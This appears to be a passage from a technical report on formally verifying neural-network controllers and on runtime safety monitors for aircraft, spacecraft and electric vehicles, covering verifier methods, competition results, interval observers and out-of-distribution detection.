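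Linear relaxation is exact here only because the example is simple. The output $h_1 - 2\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0, so its maximum is 0.5. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1, and linear relaxation gives 0.75 even with the best slope. Linear relaxation overestimates the maximum because its straight line passes above the bend in the first ReLU, allowing an output of 0.5 at $z = 0$ when the true output is 0.

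### Exact search

The verifier can remove this slack by splitting into cases. In the original network, if $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ is $x_1 - x_2$, so $y$ lies in $[0, 1]$. The other case, $x_1 \le x_2$, gives the same range. The two cases cover every input, so the bound is $[0, 1]$. Interval propagation is enough once the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ is fixed. In the modified network, the same split lowers the relaxed bound from 0.75 to the true 0.5.

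Verifiers automate this as branch and bound. They start with a bound that is quick to compute, stop if it proves the property, and otherwise split the problem in two and try again on each part. They can split the input ranges instead of the signs. In the original network, halving the range of $x_1$ lowers the interval bound from 2 to 1.5, and halving both ranges lowers it to 1. This works well with few inputs, but halving every range gives 32 boxes for five inputs and over a million for twenty.

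Constraint solvers instead look for a counterexample. Suppose a solver must find an input for which $y > 1$. It considers each ReLU as either on or off, and each case has its own equations. If $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off, then $y = x_1 - x_2$, which can't exceed 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The same reasoning rules out the reverse pattern. If both ReLUs are on or both are off, then $x_1 = x_2$ and $y = 0$. No pattern allows $y > 1$, which proves that $y \le 1$. If the engineers ask about $y > 0.9$ instead, the solver can return $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, an input that violates $y \le 0.9$.

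Good solvers avoid trying most of the patterns. When a pattern leads to a contradiction, they identify the few choices that caused it and rule out every other pattern that contains them. For ReLU networks, the search always ends eventually. Less is known about networks built from sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) shows that a procedure to settle every such question exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

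### From one command to the closed loop

An exact bound on one command isn't enough to show that the vehicle is safe, because the command changes the vehicle's state, and the new state determines the network's next input. The verifier therefore has to analyze the network and the plant together. It starts from a set of initial states, bounds the commands the network could issue, and uses the plant's equations to compute every state that could result. It repeats this for each control step and checks that none of the resulting sets contains a forbidden state.

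Suppose an aircraft starts within 1 metre of the centreline. At each step the network's command moves it sideways by $u$ metres, so an error of $e$ becomes $e + u$. If the network always steers halfway back, with $u = -e/2$, the error halves at each step and is at most about a millimetre after ten steps.

Now suppose the verifier handles the network and the plant separately. From $e$ in $[-1, 1]$, it finds that $u$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. It then adds the two ranges and gets $[-1.5, 1.5]$ for the new error. The range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends 58 metres to either side. This happens even though the bound on the network is exact, because adding the ranges ignores the fact that the aircraft steers left only when it is too far to the right.

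The remedy is to carry forward the relation between command and state. Suppose the verifier can prove only that $u$ stays within 0.05 metres of $-e/2$. The new error $e'$ then satisfies

$$|e'| \le \tfrac{1}{2}|e| + 0.05,$$

and after ten steps the limit is about 10 centimetres. The approximation adds 0.05 metres at every step, but the steering keeps shrinking what has already built up. Without that correction, ten steps would add half a metre. In an unstable system, each old error would also grow.

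The same inequality gives a guarantee with no time limit. An error of up to 1 metre leads to a new error of at most 0.55 metres, so an aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the line never leaves that band. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests verifiers on proofs of this kind over a whole bounded state space, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all 12 of its instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

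Real plants have several state variables, which causes a further loss called the wrapping effect. Evans and Armellin illustrate it with two quantities that are always equal and lie between −1 and 1. The possible pairs form a diagonal line, but a separate range for each quantity describes a whole square. If the verifier starts its next step from the square, it includes states the plant could never reach.

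Ivanov and colleagues reduce these losses by using Taylor models, which are polynomials with a worst-case error bound. Their verifier, Verisig, represents the network and the plant as a single system. On a cruise-control problem, they compared it with NNV, a verifier that analysed the two in turn. With both programs adjusted to take about the same time, Verisig computed much smaller sets of reachable states. Ivanov and colleagues think this is probably because NNV introduced extra error each time it passed results between the network and the plant.

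### Two spacecraft controllers

Evans and Armellin analysed complete space manoeuvres controlled by two neural networks. They substituted each network into the equations of motion, so that the starting state determined the whole trajectory. They then computed polynomials that express the outcome, such as how close the spacecraft comes to its target, in terms of small changes in the starting state. If every variable is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, no term of a polynomial can exceed the size of its coefficient, so the sum of those sizes bounds the outcome.

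A polynomial is accurate only near the point around which it is computed. When the estimated error exceeded a tolerance, the program split the starting region in two and computed a new polynomial for each half. Halving the region divides the error bound for this study's fourth-order polynomials by $2^5$, or 32.

The smaller controller steers a spacecraft to a rendezvous in orbit. It takes four inputs, for position and velocity in a plane, and has five hidden layers of 32 neurons. Evans and Armellin considered starting positions in a box 110 metres by 300 metres, all with the same starting velocity, and followed the motion for up to four hours. They scored the closest approach by

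$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d^2}{5^2} + \frac{s^2}{0.01^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the remaining distance in metres and $s$ the remaining speed in metres per second, and they accepted any result with $L \le 1$. The program split the box into 35 parts. In 30 of them, which covered 92.2% of the box, the bound on $L$ was acceptable. The highest bound was 2.33, and the worst results lay along one edge of the box.

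The larger controller, which has seven inputs and five hidden layers of 64 neurons, steers a spacecraft from Earth to Mars in about 1,114 days. The starting position could vary by up to 125,000 kilometres in two directions and 25,000 in the third. The outcome checked was the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars on entering the region where the planet's gravity dominates. To set the limit, Evans and Armellin simulated 10,000 optimal trajectories, took the highest arrival speed, 296 metres per second, and added 10%. The program had to divide the range of starting positions into 478 parts this time, and a large area failed. In two directions, even the smallest deviation from the planned start put the spacecraft in a part that failed. Evans and Armellin suggest that one could call this controller inadequate and retrain it.

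A part that fails is not necessarily dangerous, since the bound may be wider than the range of real outcomes. The bound could also be too narrow, because Evans and Armellin only estimate the terms that the polynomial leaves out. They fit an exponential curve to the sizes of the terms they have and extrapolate to the next order. This estimate is reasonable but not proven, so the bounds are not strictly sound. The calculation also assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that nothing disturbs the spacecraft on the way.

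### ACAS Xu and the present scale of verification

The historical test case for exact verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, about 13,000 parameters, and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. The smallest of its five outputs determines the advice. Researchers have used these networks for years because they are small, have an obvious safety purpose, and take inputs with a physical meaning, so people can specify which situations a property should cover.

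The standard test has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each verifier had 116 seconds per case. Three verifiers settled all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

The competition results also roughly indicate what each technique contributes. Besides ACAS Xu, the table includes 60 deliberately difficult cases from networks that classify small photographs.

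| Verifier | Method of proof | ACAS Xu cases proved | Difficult image cases proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | Linear relaxation without splitting | 54 | 0 |
| Agate | Interval propagation with input splitting | 85 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation with splitting | 139 | 27 |

The verifiers differ in other ways too, and Agate was an early version with a bug in how it reported counterexamples, but splitting clearly matters a lot. Even crude intervals work well with five inputs if the verifier can keep splitting the input region, but they don't with thousands of pixel values.

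In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. This rate does not generalize to all neural networks, because the people who propose the cases choose networks and properties that a verifier might plausibly handle. The vision transformers, a type of image network, have only two or three layers. The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core network, and it takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 cases allow only a single pixel to change.

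α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 difficult image cases. The networks in these cases had been trained to make proofs easier. One classified 84% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

Verification research is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and the next year's competition had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes an addition to the verifier α,β-CROWN that let it prove more properties of image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, in less time on average.

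Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entries in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step. A proof with almost no margin may therefore not hold for the network as it runs.

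Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote most of Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, over two months. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, but few engineers would trust it with an aircraft on the basis of that record. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Engineers would then need to trust only the checker, as in Sha's example of the unverifiable sorting program.

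### Turning a proof into a monitor

A proof made before deployment holds only for the inputs it covers, so each input must be checked for coverage during operation, and that check can serve as the monitor. Engineers divide the input space into regions, prove a bound for each, and keep the regions whose bounds lie inside the safe set. The monitor then triggers the fallback if none of the stored regions contains the current input.

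For the two-ReLU network, the monitor checks that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, which takes four comparisons. If $x_1 = 1.7$ and $x_2 = 0$, it triggers the fallback without checking the output, which would have been 1.7 degrees, over the limit. If $x_1 = 1.2$ instead, it also triggers the fallback, although the output of 1.2 degrees would have been safe. The monitor raises a false alarm whenever an input outside the proved region would have produced a safe output.

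Here it would be simpler to check whether $y$ exceeds 1.5. A proof is worthwhile when the monitor can't judge a command by looking at it alone, as often happens in a closed loop. In the rendezvous, each thrust command may look reasonable even though the spacecraft is on course to miss its target four hours later. An operator with Evans and Armellin's map could check the starting position against the 30 acceptable parts before the manoeuvre begins, which would leave plenty of time for the fallback.

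The monitor has to allow for errors in its own measurements. If the position could be wrong by 2 metres, the operator should accept only positions at least 2 metres inside the acceptable area. The starting velocity is a bigger problem, because the map assumes one exact value and no real spacecraft will match it. The engineers would have to repeat the calculation for a range of velocities, which adds two dimensions to split.

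Checking an operating domain is a looser version of the same task. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a system approved only for certain conditions must detect, with assured accuracy, whether those conditions hold. They suggest dividing driving into very narrow domains, such as dense traffic or open motorway, each with its own backup. Recognising the current domain might be simple enough to do without machine learning. But "dense traffic" is a verbal description, and a proof about a network needs numerical limits on the network's inputs.

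### Camera images, retraining and wide bounds

Input ranges are hard to specify when the network's input is a camera image. The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so a range for each one describes a set of real situations. Nobody can write down ranges of pixel values that contain every image of a taxiway and nothing else. Researchers usually take one image and prove that the network is robust to slight changes in each pixel. Such proofs are of little use to a monitor, because a new camera image will almost never be that close to an image already checked.

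One competition benchmark makes the changes to the image more realistic by moving the camera instead of altering each pixel independently. Its proofs cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A taxiing aircraft moves much farther than that between two frames.

Another approach replaces the camera with a trained image generator. The competition includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, much like Cofer's. Its designers joined it to a generator that produces an image from four numbers: the distance from the centreline, the heading error, and two that represent variations in the surroundings. The verifier can treat the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. For each region of the input space, it has to prove that the steering command stays within a set margin of a linear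 formula. If it succeeds, engineers have something close to a transfer function for the camera-based controller in that region.

That guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, which excludes a smear on the lens or a shadow that it was not trained to produce. To use the guarantee, a monitor would have to establish that the generator could have produced the real image, which is itself a hard perception problem.

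Any retraining also voids a proof, because the proof depends on the exact weights. Ivanov and colleagues state as an assumption that the weights are known and fixed. For a network the size of ACAS Xu this is a minor problem, since engineers can rerun the verifier on each new version, and if the property no longer holds they get a counterexample to study. The lidar monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested was harder to keep up to date, since every new version of the controller required thousands of simulated drives.

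For larger networks, a second proof may be harder than the first. One of the competition's benchmarks rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Engineers could therefore retrain a controller, get equally good behaviour, and find that the verifier now runs out of time.

The remaining problem is that the bound can be too wide. With a safe limit of 1.5 degrees, a monitor that relied on the interval bound of 2 would have to trigger the fallback for every possible input, though all of them are safe. Splitting the input region helps but takes more computation. In an illustration by Evans and Armellin, a single bound over the whole region proves none of it safe, two bounds prove half of it safe, and eight prove three quarters safe. A sound bound that is too wide never causes a missed detection on the inputs it covers, but it can cause so many false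 alarms that nobody would use the controller.

### The dispute over guaranteed approaches

The case for seeking guarantees rests on the limits of testing. Evans and Armellin argue that random simulations check a finite number of points and can't establish what happens between them. This matters more for neural networks than for most systems, because tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can completely change the output. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about rare failures. To show by testing alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about 115,000 years.

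Engineers avoid this problem with conventional aircraft by examining the design and becoming confident that it contains few or no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who is 95% confident that a system is free of faults, and then sees it run for $n$ hours without failing, can expect about another $10n$ hours without a failure. Without that prior confidence, the chance of another $n$ hours without a failure is only about 50%. A proof about a network could in principle supply some of the missing confidence.

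The aviation industry is interested for this reason. Collins Aerospace gave the competition a benchmark of networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, and it described such checks as a step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. Structural coverage testing can't show this for a neural network. Seven verifiers settled all 62 cases and found counterexamples to 17 of the properties, which would have been useful even without any proofs.

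Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless describe proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative. These proposals aim to prove that an AI system will meet a written safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby think the understanding needed to keep faults out of learned components is currently out of reach, and they would rather place conventionally engineered guards around those components. They object to robustness proofs because the techniques have worked only on relatively simple systems, not on something like a self-driving car's object detector. They also consider robustness the wrong goal, because engineers need accurate perception.

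The 2026 results weaken the objection about scale but do not remove it. Verifiers now handle networks with millions of parameters, but the object detector in the competition is still heavily reduced. Faster verifiers may eventually handle full-size detectors.

Robustness proofs would not answer the objection about accuracy, because a network can be perfectly robust and still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow however the pixels change. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. The fault lay partly in how the car combined data from its sensors, which a robustness proof for each classifier would not have covered.

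The disagreement therefore depends a lot on which component people mean. For a small controller whose inputs are a few physical quantities, engineers can specify both the inputs and the forbidden outputs, and verifiers can often determine within minutes whether the controller could produce one of those outputs. Guarantees of this kind already exist. For a network that turns camera images into a description of the world, nobody has formally stated what a correct output would be, so a verifier has no adequate property to prove. Designers of a system with both components could prove a bound for the controller but would still need another way to catch errors in its inputs.

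## Checking outputs against a model of the controller during operation

Engineers can't yet prove a useful bound for most camera-based controllers, so monitors for these controllers usually rely on weaker knowledge of what the controller does. The simplest monitor stores only a permitted range of outputs. More complex ones predict the right output for the current situation, or the vehicle's movement over the next few seconds. Monitors that use more knowledge can catch subtler faults, but they take more work to build and to update when the controller changes.

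### Fixed output limits

A monitor with a fixed limit checks that each output lies between two stored numbers, without using the input. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, used such limits on a taxiing system much like Cofer's. The network estimates the aircraft's heading error as well as its distance from the centreline. One of the monitor's rules requires the heading estimate to stay between −10 and 10 degrees.

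Applying this rule strictly would raise needless alarms, because the network sometimes gives a brief odd reading that the steering soon corrects for. The monitor therefore ignores excursions shorter than two seconds, and a further rule can limit them to three in any 20 seconds. Another rule raises an alarm only when a large heading error has lasted about ten seconds. Waiting that long uses up some of the safety margin. At 5 metres per second, the maximum speed the rules allow, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course drifts 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds.

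Some faults produce values that are individually normal but follow an abnormal pattern over time. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, added rules that raise an alarm if the estimates stop changing for too long, jump about or oscillate. Such rules should catch a frozen camera image, for example, without analysing what the image contains.

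Checks on the size and rate of change of outputs can't catch a wrong output of ordinary size that changes at an ordinary rate. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives an example from simulations of a taxiing aircraft. In many runs, the system followed an imaginary line parallel to the real centreline and more than 5 metres away from it. While the aircraft follows such a line, the network's estimate of the error stays close to zero, which matches an output monitor's model of a well-behaved system.

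### Limits that depend on the situation

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the same output can be acceptable in some circumstances and not in others. A car's speed limit should be lower in bad weather, for example. Steering is similar. A car with wheelbase $L$, speed $v$ and steering angle $\theta$ has a sideways acceleration of roughly $v^2 \tan\theta / L$. If the sideways acceleration must not exceed $a$, then

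$$\tan\theta \le \frac{aL}{v^2}.$$

With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and $a$ = 2 metres per second squared, the steering limit is 12.6 degrees at 5 metres per second but 1.4 degrees at 15. A fixed limit would have to be 1.4 degrees to be safe at both speeds, and the car could then hardly turn a corner. The variable limit blocks a 10-degree command at 15 metres per second but allows it at 5. It still allows a command to turn one degree left when the road bends right, and it fails if the speed sensor is wrong.

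*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which in extreme cases can overheat uncontrollably. The paper therefore proposes a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to decide whether to block the network's estimate. For instance, the monitor might block an estimate of 20% when the voltage is close to its maximum.

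As in aviation, the aim is to put the strict safety requirements on the simple monitor. Skoglund and colleagues warn that this works only if the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of the network. Otherwise, some of those requirements still apply to the network, and engineers have to produce evidence that it meets them.

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, lists the typical ways a sensor fails. Its signal can go out of range, be off by a constant amount, oscillate, or stick at a value within the valid range. The learned estimator acts as a sensor and can fail in all of these ways. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor can cover some of these failures, and that the rest require testing the network itself under ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles.

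They then tested how a common fault, a bit stuck at 0 or 1, affects a pre-trained network that makes each estimate from 300 time steps of data. In each test they fixed one bit of one input for a whole discharge of the battery, and they repeated this for 62 of the 64 bits in each input. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current and then temperature. Yet when they fixed bits at 0, the temperature data changed the most. The size of an input error was therefore a poor guide to the size of the output error, so the designer of a monitor can't rank sensor faults by looking at the inputs alone.

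Some of these faults are much easier to catch than others. The network receives every input on a scale from 0 to 1. One bit stuck at 1 turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6, which a range check on the inputs would detect. A different bit stuck at 0 turns 0.4 into nearly zero, which the check would accept because it is within range. If the monitor read the same faulty voltage signal as the network, the fault could cause errors in both.

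The data came from only six discharge cycles, and the network was designed for room temperature. Skoglund and colleagues have not yet tested the monitor, so the case is evidence that a monitor is needed, but not that theirs works.

### Reference models

A range can't reveal that a battery estimate has stuck at 50%, because 50% is a perfectly good value. A reference model can, because it predicts what the output should be now. If $f(x)$ is the controller's output and $g(x)$ the model's prediction, the monitor raises an alarm when

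$$|f(x) - g(x)| > \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

For the battery, $g$ could be coulomb counting, a conventional method that adds up the charge flowing in and out. A battery with a capacity of 100 ampere-hours that delivers 20 amperes loses 20 percentage points of charge an hour. If the network's estimate stops changing, the difference between it and the count exceeds a tolerance of 5 points after 15 minutes. However, a current sensor that reads 1 ampere too low adds an error of 1 point to the count every hour, so after five hours this error alone could use up the tolerance.

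Let $r(x)$ be the correct output, and suppose that $g(x)$ is always within $\eta$ of it. By the triangle inequality, the monitor then catches every controller error larger than $\varepsilon + \eta$ and never raises an alarm for an error smaller than $\varepsilon - \eta$. For example, if a steering model is accurate to 2 degrees and the tolerance is 3 degrees, the monitor catches all errors above 5 degrees and raises no alarm for errors below 1 degree. It may or may not raise an alarm for errors between 1 and 5 degrees.

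The faults a monitor can detect depend on where $g$ comes from. Fitting $g$ to recordings of the controller is easy, but the resulting model reproduces the controller's training faults. Cofer's network, trained on morning data, gave wrong estimates in the afternoon. If engineers fit $g$ to recordings that include the afternoon, $g$ will predict the same wrong estimates, and the monitor will find no discrepancy. The monitor can still detect departures from the controller's usual behaviour, such as those caused by corrupted weights or a failing processor. Engineers must also refit $g$ whenever they retrain the controller.

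A model of the correct output avoids this problem, but if $g$ were accurate in every situation and fast enough to use, engineers could let it control the vehicle and remove the neural network. A useful model of this kind must therefore be worse than the controller in some way but still good enough to recognise a dangerous error.

A rough model of the controller is enough when the safe set is wide. If steering errors of up to 5 degrees are harmless, the monitor can use a model accurate to 2 degrees, while a network accurate to half a degree still gives a much smoother ride than the model would. The Boeing 777 uses an old, well-understood controller to guard a better one for a similar reason. Even a rough model is harder to find for a network that interprets camera images. Cofer's team relied instead on independent measurements of the aircraft's position.

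### Interval observers

An interval observer predicts a range for the plant's state rather than a single output. It combines a model of the plant with limits on what the controller can do, and corrects the range with each new measurement.

The taxiing example from the section on proofs shows how. An aircraft is $e$ metres from the centreline, and at each step its network moves it sideways by an amount within 0.05 metres of $-e/2$. Suppose that wind can add another 0.05 metres in either direction. The next error is then

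$$e' = \tfrac{1}{2}e + d, \qquad |d| \le 0.1.$$

A sensor measures $y = e + n$, where the noise $n$ is at most 0.1 metres in either direction. The designer chooses a number $K$, called the gain, which determines how strongly the measurement corrects the range. Since $e = y - n$, the equation can also be written as

$$e' = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - K\right)e + K(y - n) + d.$$

If the current error lies between $l$ and $h$, and $K$ is between 0 and ½, the next error lies between

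$$l' = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - K\right)l + Ky - 0.1K - 0.1$$

and

$$h' = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - K\right)h + Ky + 0.1K + 0.1.$$

With a gain of $K$ = ¼, each step divides the width of the range by four and adds 0.25 metres. A range that starts 2 metres wide shrinks to 0.75 metres after one step and settles at about 0.33 metres. Without any measurements ($K$ = 0), it would settle at 0.4 metres. If $K$ were greater than ½, the factor in front of $h$ would be negative and the formula would no longer give a valid upper limit.

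The monitor can trigger the fallback if any part of the predicted range lies outside the safe region. It can also compare the next measurement with the predicted range. If the measurement is more than 0.1 metres outside the range, at least one assumption must be false. The comparison alone doesn't show whether the sensor has failed, the wind is stronger than expected, or the network isn't behaving as the engineers assumed.

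Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, designed an interval observer for systems with outside disturbances and measurement noise. It needs only one gain, whereas an earlier design that considered neither disturbances nor noise needed two. Lan used an observer because most verification methods take too much computation to run on board. In simulations of a numerical example and an adaptive cruise control system, the observer tracked the state and predicted it one step ahead. Lan also sees potential for using it to detect sensor faults.

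The range is certain to contain the true state only while the plant model is accurate and noise and disturbance stay within their assumed limits. A car on an icy road could violate those assumptions. The observer also has to bound the network's output over a range of states at every step, which is practical when the inputs are distance and speed, but not when they are camera images.

### NASA's safety envelope for a taxiing aircraft

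He and colleagues used simulation to map the conditions in which a whole camera-based taxiing system works. In the flight simulator X-Plane, they had the aircraft taxi down the runway from different starting headings and distances from the centreline. A statistical program called SYSAI fitted a model to the results and used it to choose the next starting conditions. It concentrated the runs near the boundary between success and failure rather than on cases where the outcome was already clear.

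A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a chosen distance of the centreline. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. With the 40-foot limit, the aircraft succeeded much more often when it started to the left of the line than to the right. He and colleagues suggest that the training data, the camera's position or the steering controller might explain the difference.

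The program then estimated the boundary of the safety envelope, the region of starting points from which the aircraft is expected to stay within 40 feet. He and Schumann turned the envelope into a rule that the aircraft may start taxiing only from inside it. The monitor can apply this rule without predicting any of the network's outputs. But the envelope is a statistical estimate from a limited number of runs, so it could include a dangerous starting point, which a correct proof would rule out.

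The same method showed that the network performed worse at some times of day. It had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., and by mid-afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that caused errors. The monitor by He and Schumann allows taxiing between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. That cutoff seems late, because they report that performance drops after 2 p.m., and the 2022 study found it satisfactory only until about 1 p.m.

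A dark spot of dirt on the camera lens made little difference in most parts of the image but was dangerous near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor uses conventional software to locate any blocked area and compares it with a map of the dangerous regions, so it doesn't stop the aircraft for a harmless spot. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when a spot appears in a region that is dangerous for the first.

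These maps describe particular networks, so engineers have to redo them after retraining. Each simulation runs in real time and takes about three minutes, so a thousand runs would take 50 hours on one machine. Some of the rules also use the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position. If that estimate is wrong, the monitor may apply the wrong rule. Neither study reports how often the complete monitor missed a failure or raised a false alarm.

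### Forecasting safety violations

A wrong output can be harmless, as when a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. Sharifi and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to forecast violations by the whole system from the component's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent true deviations, and conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. The monitor doesn't need access to the component's weights or training data, which suppliers often don't share.

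The data came from 1,996 simulated aircraft taxi runs of about 200 seconds each. The aircraft was in violation when it was at least 5 metres from the centreline or at least 5 degrees off its heading. The data also included recordings of a simulated car that had to stay within 5 metres of the centre of its track. Of the four forecasting models compared, a neural network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate at predicting violations in the next three seconds. It took about 2 milliseconds per forecast.

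The model forecasts a probability distribution for the deviation, so the monitor can be set to be more or less cautious. At the median setting, it raises an alarm if the median forecast crosses the limit. At the 99.5% setting, it raises an alarm unless the model gives at least a 99.5% probability that the deviation will stay below the limit.

| Requirement | Violations missed, median → 99.5% setting | Share of alarms that were false, median → 99.5% setting |
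|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | 1.5% → under 0.1% | 0.7% → 8% |
| Aircraft heading | 38% → 7% | 20% → 69% |
| Car position | 37% → 1.5% | 12% → 40% |

The result for aircraft position is probably weak evidence of early warning, even though it looks excellent. The published error counts imply that about 49,000 forecast windows contained a position violation, spread over about 1,040 runs, or roughly 47 windows per run. A three-second forecast can warn of a new violation in at most three one-second steps, so in most of these windows the aircraft must already have been too far from the line, perhaps while following an imaginary one. It's easy to forecast that such an aircraft will still be too far away a moment later.

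Heading violations were much shorter, at about five windows per run, so they test the forecasts better. At the cautious setting, the monitor missed 7% of them and raised about 4,800 false alarms. The test covered the last fifth of each run, so that is roughly one false alarm every 17 seconds of taxiing. The model had trained on the earlier part of the same runs and might do worse on an entirely new run.

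The monitor also needs the aircraft's true deviation from the centreline up to the present, for example from GPS. Even a simple monitor could use that measurement to tell that the aircraft had left the centreline. The forecast adds up to three seconds of warning. Sharifi and colleagues chose three seconds because it is the minimum time a person needs to take over. When they extended the forecast to 12 seconds, this model became less accurate.

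### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Reference models, safety envelopes and forecasts all come from past data, so a monitor that uses one should check whether it still applies. The most direct method is to measure how far the current input is from the nearest training example and raise an alarm if the distance is too great.

Because the distance takes all the variables into account together, it can detect unusual combinations of them. In He and Schumann's training data, the aircraft started near the beginning of the runway and taxied down it normally. The data included large sideways errors and positions far down the runway, but didn't adequately cover the two together. A monitor that measured the distance to the nearest training example would flag that combination, whereas one that checked each variable against its own range would not.

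Distance is harder to define for images, because a slight camera movement may change thousands of pixels even though the scene is the same. Sharifi and colleagues describe two tools that work from outside the component and compare images in other ways. DeepRoad uses a separate image network to extract features from each image and measures the distance between those features. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. If it reconstructs an image badly, the image is probably unlike the ones it trained on.

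Another method checks the network's activation pattern, the on-off pattern of its neurons. Engineers store the patterns that the training data produced, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new input produces a pattern too different from all of them. Take the earlier network with two ReLUs, one of which is on when $x_1 > x_2$ and the other when $x_2 > x_1$. Suppose that $x_1$ was the larger input in all the training data. An input with $x_2$ larger switches on the other ReLU and triggers an alarm. But an input of $x_1 = 1.7$ and $x_2 = 0$ triggers no alarm, although the output of 1.7 degrees exceeds the safe limit of 1.5, because the pattern records which neurons are on but not how strongly.

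A network can be wrong on familiar inputs, since networks make mistakes on their own training data, and right on unfamiliar ones. Tests of familiarity therefore miss some errors and raise some false alarms, even when they measure familiarity perfectly.

### Attribution-based confidence

Attribution-based confidence tests how easily the network changes its answer. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the procedure for a network that sorts inputs into classes:

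1. Compare the network's output for the current input with its output for a baseline input, and calculate how much each feature, such as a pixel, contributed to the difference. This is the feature's attribution.
2. Generate a set of altered copies of the input. The more a feature contributed, the more likely the procedure is to change it.
3. Run the network on every copy. The confidence is the fraction of copies that get the same class as the original.

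If the network gives 93 of 100 altered copies of an image the same class, the confidence is 0.93. An image has far too many pixels for the procedure to test every combination of changes, so it concentrates on the pixels that matter most. The procedure treats the network as a black box, so engineers can keep using it after they retrain the network, although they may need to validate the confidence scores again. Using 100 copies requires 100 extra runs of the network for each decision. A steering controller doesn't output classes, so its engineers would have to decide how much the command may change before a copy counts as disagreeing.

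A low score is a useful warning that the network's answer depends on small details of the input. A high score is much less informative, because it means only that the network gives the same answer to similar inputs, and that answer may be wrong for all of them.

A stable output is no evidence that the network handled an unfamiliar input correctly. For example, a classifier trained on sensor readings from 0 to 10 might report an obstacle whenever a reading exceeds 5. If the reading is 5.2 and copies of it are spread evenly up to 1 on either side, 60% of them stay above 5, so the confidence is 0.6. If a broken sensor reads 1,000, every copy stays above 5 and the confidence is 1, even though the classifier was trained on nothing like it.

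The same can happen with a camera. If something covers the lens, the image is black, and slightly altered copies of it are nearly black too. A network that estimates "on the centreline" for one may well do so for all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore use attribution-based confidence to check the health of the network but not to detect unfamiliar surroundings, and only alongside other monitors.

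## Confidence scores and error flags from the learned component

Attribution-based confidence comes from an outside procedure that runs the network on altered inputs. Many networks also compute their own confidence score with every answer. A monitor that uses this score needs no model of the controller and almost no extra computation, because it only has to trigger the fallback whenever the score is below a threshold. This protects the plant only if the score is low when the controller is wrong.

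### Built-in tests and self-checking pairs

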